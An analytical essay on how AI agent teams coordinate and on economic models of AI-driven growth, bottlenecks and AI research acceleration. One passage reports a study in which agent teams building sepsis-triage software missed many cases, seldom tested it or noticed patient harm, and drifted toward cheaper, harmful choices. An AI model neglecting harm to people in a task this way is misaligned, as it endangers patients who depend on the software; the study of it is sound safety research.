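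In another simulation, agents had to fit urgent patients into a clinic's full calendar. Opus 5's team missed some patients whose details arrived in pieces, but in 80 percent of those failures at least one agent had all the relevant facts. Paliskara and colleagues then gave the agents three instructions, including one to book the patient before ending the call. The success rate of Sonnet 5's teams rose from 65 to 92 percent, higher than that of Opus 5's teams without the instructions (71 percent) or a single Opus 5 agent handling every patient (84 percent).

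So a few good rules improved the weaker model's results more than switching to the stronger model would have. This is the strongest evidence here for coordination, but only the teams received the new instructions, and the single agent might have improved just as much with them. Someone also had to work out what was going wrong before writing the rules.

Agents with a shared goal have similar problems. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same model, to build software that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both, because treating 27 patients out of 100 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 costs $1,445 on average. The agents had to decide which target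 to miss.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and no more than 5 for two less capable models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Using better models evidently doesn't eliminate the gap or consistently widen it.

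Agents in teams mostly stuck to their assigned parts. They were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Those three behaviours statistically account for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and write down the safety requirements for everyone. Software that missed more patients also cost less, so this study is better evidence of what teams choose to do than of what they are able to do.

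### What copying changes

These teams resemble human ones in most ways, but a company can copy an AI's skills in full, the advantage over people that Yudkowsky pointed to. Evans and colleagues point out that agents can already copy themselves, give each copy part of a task and recombine the results.

In Henrich's model, a group needs about 4,550 people to keep the harder craft skill because each learner copies imperfectly. If copying is exact, a single copy is enough, so any group can keep what it knows, however small or isolated it is.

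The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel based a 2025 essay about fully automated firms on this difference between people and AIs. The strongest version of the argument adds that copies could share what they learn after being copied. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 copies of an AI engineer, and each learns one useful thing a day. After 100 days, each copy knows 100 new things if they don't share. If the firm can combine the lessons, each copy knows up to 100,000, minus any duplicates. Each copy would then hold the kind of knowledge that is spread across many people in Henrich's collective brain.

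The experiments with teams test only the first half of this, because their agents began with identical skills but couldn't pool their experience. In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, each agent had its own conversation and knew about the others' work only through messages and shared files. Human colleagues also communicate this way, and lose information in the same way. In the last simulation by Paliskara and colleagues, personal assistants placed a group order or booking. One user's special request was nearly always sent to the agent that made the final decision, but it had reached that agent's working memory by the time of the decision in only about half to two-thirds of cases.

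Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that agents might one day avoid this bottleneck by sharing their internal states directly instead of putting them into words, which they think could change their results. If this worked well, much of the evidence that teams waste effort on communication would no longer apply.

Exact copying also has a drawback, because copies with the same information tend to do the same thing. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to spread their requests across services with limited capacity. In two of the models, groups completed more requests when each member received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. Both cases used the same numbers overall, and the agents chose each service about equally often, so only the variation within each group differed.

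Variation also mattered in Henrich's model, where some copying errors turn out to be improvements. Perfect copying produces no such errors, so new ideas have to come from what each copy does afterwards. Mixing different models to restore some variety hasn't helped much so far. In a small web research test by Kim, Gu and colleagues, mixed teams with a manager scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams whose members worked as equals scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members.

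## How fast could AI raise economic growth if organisation limits it?

Even if an AI designs a drug in an afternoon, the company still has to test it on patients, satisfy a regulator and agree a price with insurers before the drug becomes available. Economists call such slow steps bottlenecks or weak links. Whether AI comes as one strong model or a large team, its effect on growth depends on how many of these steps it can speed up.

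### How slow tasks limit the total

Suppose an economy needs many equally important tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. This means that when one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, people use only about 0.5 percent more of it relative to the other. If AI multiplies the output of 90 percent of the tasks by s, and the other 10 percent don't change, then:

total output = 1 / (0.9/s + 0.1)

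| Output of the fast tasks | Total output | Share of spending on the slow tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 10% |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 18% |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 53% |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 92% |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 100% |

However good AI gets at the fast tasks, total output rises at most tenfold. The last column shows Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in 1967. Things that take little time to produce become cheap, so people spend most of their money on things that are still slow to produce.

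A bottleneck of this kind limits how far output can rise, but not how fast it gets there. A tenfold rise would still be very large, since it takes 116 years at 2 percent annual growth. If it happened in 20 years, growth would average 12 percent a year.

The figure of ten also depends on the elasticity. The limit is 2.7 times at an elasticity of 0.3 and 1,000 times at 0.75. The figure of ten assumes, too, that the slow tasks get no extra workers. If everyone whose job AI took over moved to the remaining tasks, ten times as many people would do each of them, and the limit would be 100 times. But that would mean retraining most of the workforce as nurses, electricians and so on, which would be a huge reorganisation.

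Much of the slow work may be coordination: managing people, negotiating deals and checking results. If coordination makes up six of the ten remaining percentage points and AI learns to do it too, the limit rises from 10 to 25 times. Organisation is therefore a tight limit on growth only if AI is bad at organising. Automating the last few tasks raises the limit far more than automating the first few. Cutting the slow share from 50 to 45 percent raises the limit only from 2 to 2.2 times, but cutting it from 10 to 5 percent raises it from 10 to 20 times.

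### Does automation ever finish?

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) started the current line of work with *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which combined Baumol's idea with Joseph Zeira's earlier model of automation. They wanted to explain why American growth had been so steady through a century of automation, when Zeira's model implied it should have sped up.

In one of their examples, people automate a constant share of the *remaining* tasks each year. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1 percent of those tasks a year eventually gives steady growth of about 2 percent a year, as workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Automation greatly changes the economy but never speeds up growth. After a century, people still do 37 percent of the tasks.

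Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider what happens if AI automates every task. In one set of scenarios, they assume that full automation would multiply output by 100. To see why automating the last tasks matters, suppose that AI takes over 1 percent of the *original* tasks each year, makes each of them 100 times as productive, and leaves the rest unchanged. The elasticity is again 0.5.

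| Year | Total output | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 times | 1% |
| 50 | 2 times | 2% |
| 90 | 9 times | 9% |
| 98 | 34 times | 33% |
| 100 | 100 times | 99% |

Growth would look normal for half a century, then output would triple in the last two years as the final bottlenecks disappeared. The same assumption about weak links can therefore produce steady or explosive growth, depending on whether people keep finding tasks that AI can't do.

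Erdil and Besiroglu also point out that developers can copy AI workers. More output pays for more AI workers, who find ideas that raise output again. Kremer's model has the same feedback between output and human population. They argue that automation would be slow enough to prevent explosive growth only if AI that can do everything needed far more computing power or data than the AI that first speeds up growth. They find explosive growth plausible but don't think anyone should be confident of it, partly because governments might restrict AI and physical production might not keep up.

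### What past automation suggests

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to quantify weak links using American history since 1950. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task was automated in each year. By their measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They estimate that if people had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, productivity growth since then would have been at least 87 percent lower, even if the existing machines had kept improving.

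They then simulated the future twice, with an elasticity of 0.3. In the first simulation, machines' productivity at each task grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, as it has in American business overall. Economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be without the acceleration. In the second, the difference is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry. Economic growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

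In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether AI eventually does every task or people always keep 3 percent of them. Decades of steady growth would therefore not show that some bottlenecks are permanent.

The historical estimates are sensitive to how fast ChatGPT judged automation to be. If it overstated the pace by a factor of two, the gap of 3.6 points shrinks to 0.1. More importantly, both simulations base AI's improvement on how machines improved in the past. The computer industry depended on human engineers for the last forty years, so even the faster simulation doesn't include AI that takes over the engineering from the start.

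Critics mostly object to the timing. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation to come sooner than Jones allows, and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones defends the slower view in another paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), noting that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. That describes computers up to now well, but it is less clearly true of AI systems that choose their own approach to a problem.

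### When AI improves AI

Tom Davidson and his co-authors model that possibility. In the idea production function, growth usually fades unless the research effort keeps rising. If AI does all the research, improving the AI also increases the research effort. With no penalty for duplicated work, progress then accelerates whenever φ, the effect of old ideas on finding new ones, is above zero. The estimate of φ for computer chips was about 0.8, which is high enough for progress to accelerate, but the final published estimate for the whole American economy was about −2.1, which is too low.

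*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows how an economy might overcome this. Advances in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if together these feedbacks outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

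They say bottlenecks don't change this result if task automation advances fast enough. That is also true in the models above, but Jones and Tonetti dispute how fast automation will advance. The simulation also starts with software research fully automated, so it doesn't show how hard the last steps of that research would be to automate.

In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research group Forethought estimates how likely each feedback loop is to keep AI progress accelerating without help from the others. It puts the chance at about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip designs and 80 percent for building more chips. The chip-building loop is the most likely to keep going, but it also depends most on factories, power stations and building permits.

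### Forty years to use electricity well

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes a similar case, in which factories benefited only slowly from electric power. In a steam-driven factory, one engine turned a long shaft near the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts.

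The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work was done instead of crowding them around the shaft, and could stop one without stopping the rest. This usually required a new building and a new way of running the factory, and owners were reluctant to scrap factories that still worked. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the surge in American factory productivity came in the 1920s.

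Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will follow a similar path. They say that building useful products takes longer than improving AI methods, and that changing how people and organisations work takes longer still. A hospital can buy a diagnostic system in a day, but it also has to change who checks the results, who is liable for mistakes and how its doctors spend their time. On this view, AI could improve very quickly while the economy changes over decades.

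In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used delays of this kind to explain why productivity growth had fallen by half over a decade in which AI systems became much more capable. They considered three other explanations, including that the hopes for AI were false, but thought delays were the most important.

The precedent shows that a technology can be ready long before organisations are. But I don't think forty years is a good estimate for AI. Much of that delay came from how long factory buildings last, and companies can replace software far more quickly. Unlike electricity, AI can also help companies reorganise, by writing the new software, training the staff and drafting the contracts.

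### Can AI do the organising?

Two recent papers suggest that AI could ease the limits that organisation places on growth. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy well because so much useful knowledge is local, fleeting or hard to put into words. AI weakens this argument because it can record knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and process far more information than a human manager.

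One of their examples is a café chain. A local manager has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes if she owns the ovens, because she can still profit from that knowledge if she falls out with head office. That favours local ownership as long as nobody else can get her knowledge. If AI can extract it from sales records, head office can own everything and coordinate all the cafés. In their model, if a manager on her own could get 20 percent of the value of her extra effort, central ownership is certain to be better once joint direction makes that effort more than 60 percent more valuable.

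They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find early evidence largely consistent with this, though it mostly concerns older information technology. The model shows who should make decisions, but it doesn't estimate how much faster the economy would grow. They also warn that people may invest less in their own skills, and that concentrated economic power can become political power.

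Peyman Shahidi and co-authors emphasise markets instead in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025). The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because finding partners, bargaining and enforcing contracts in a market is expensive. AI agents could do this cheaply for people, who might then buy from strangers what a firm now does in-house. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect bigger firms, but either change would reduce coordination costs. Halving those costs doubled output per person in the Becker and Murphy example, so the possible gains are large.

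Easier coordination can also create new bottlenecks. Shahidi and co-authors mention congestion. If agents can apply for jobs effortlessly, an employer might get 10,000 applications instead of 100 and have to work out which are genuine. Today's teams of agents also spend a lot of effort communicating with each other. AI has made some organising much easier, but no one has yet shown that it can run a large organisation well.

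### Faster research at Anthropic

AI companies are the best place to look for early effects, because they have the newest models and few old habits to change. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where it held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

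METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

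METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions include details about bottlenecks, which would be especially useful for forecasting growth. METR took no payment from Anthropic and had the right to disclose that the company had made redactions, so its estimate is more credible than a company's own claim. But outsiders can't check the redacted evidence, so they still have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

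Doubling the pace of progress probably took much more than a doubling of researchers' output. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers also need computing power for experiments, which AI doesn't directly provide. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, estimates that AI may be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve times. Kwa (2026), also of METR, estimates a minimum from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good as before, all of Kwa's models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output.

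How much faster software progress can get depends on how well researchers' work can substitute for experiments. Cotra's simple model uses an elasticity of substitution of 1 and treats the two as equally important. Researchers who are twelve times as productive then make software progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundredfold gain would make it ten times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, the twelvefold gain makes progress only 1.8 times as fast, and even an unlimited gain would at most double it. Cotra infers that software progress is now two to three times as fast, but this estimate is too uncertain to choose between these models. Anthropic may be at the start of a rapid acceleration, or already close to the limit set by its computing power.

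### What to watch for

The wider economy has not changed as dramatically. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on December 8, reports that American output per hour outside farming rose 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter. Since late 2019 it has grown 2.3 percent a year, faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but about the same as the 2.2 percent average since 1947.

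This is consistent with METR's finding, because faster progress on benchmarks takes time to turn into products, and every forecast here allows for slow growth at first. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter alone, the highest since 2020, but a single quarter's figure is unreliable. The first estimate, in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), was more than a percentage point lower.

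Several years of productivity growth above 5 percent, without a recession just before, would be strong evidence for the faster forecasts. Growth that stayed between 2 and 3 percent into the late 2030s, even though AI did nearly all programming and office work, would favour Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation. If new companies built around AI grew much faster than old ones that had bought the same software, that would fit the history of electricity.

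If people keep doing essential tasks that AI can't, the share of income that goes to workers should eventually rise, as spending on the slow tasks did in the first example. If AI takes over those tasks too, the share should fall towards zero. It was 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This is only weak evidence of rapid automation, because the share had been falling since long before companies began using AI agents.

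Another measurement like METR's could give an earlier signal than any national statistic. If AI did more and more of Anthropic's research but progress stayed at about twice the old rate, computing power or some other bottleneck would probably be responsible. If the rate rose to four or five times the old one without a matching increase in computing power, the weak links in AI research would be limiting progress less than an elasticity of 0.5 implies. Growth in the rest of the economy would then depend more on how quickly other organisations could use the results. Companies that let AI manage projects, negotiate with suppliers and approve finished work would provide better evidence on that, especially if they published how much time their human managers still spent on each task.
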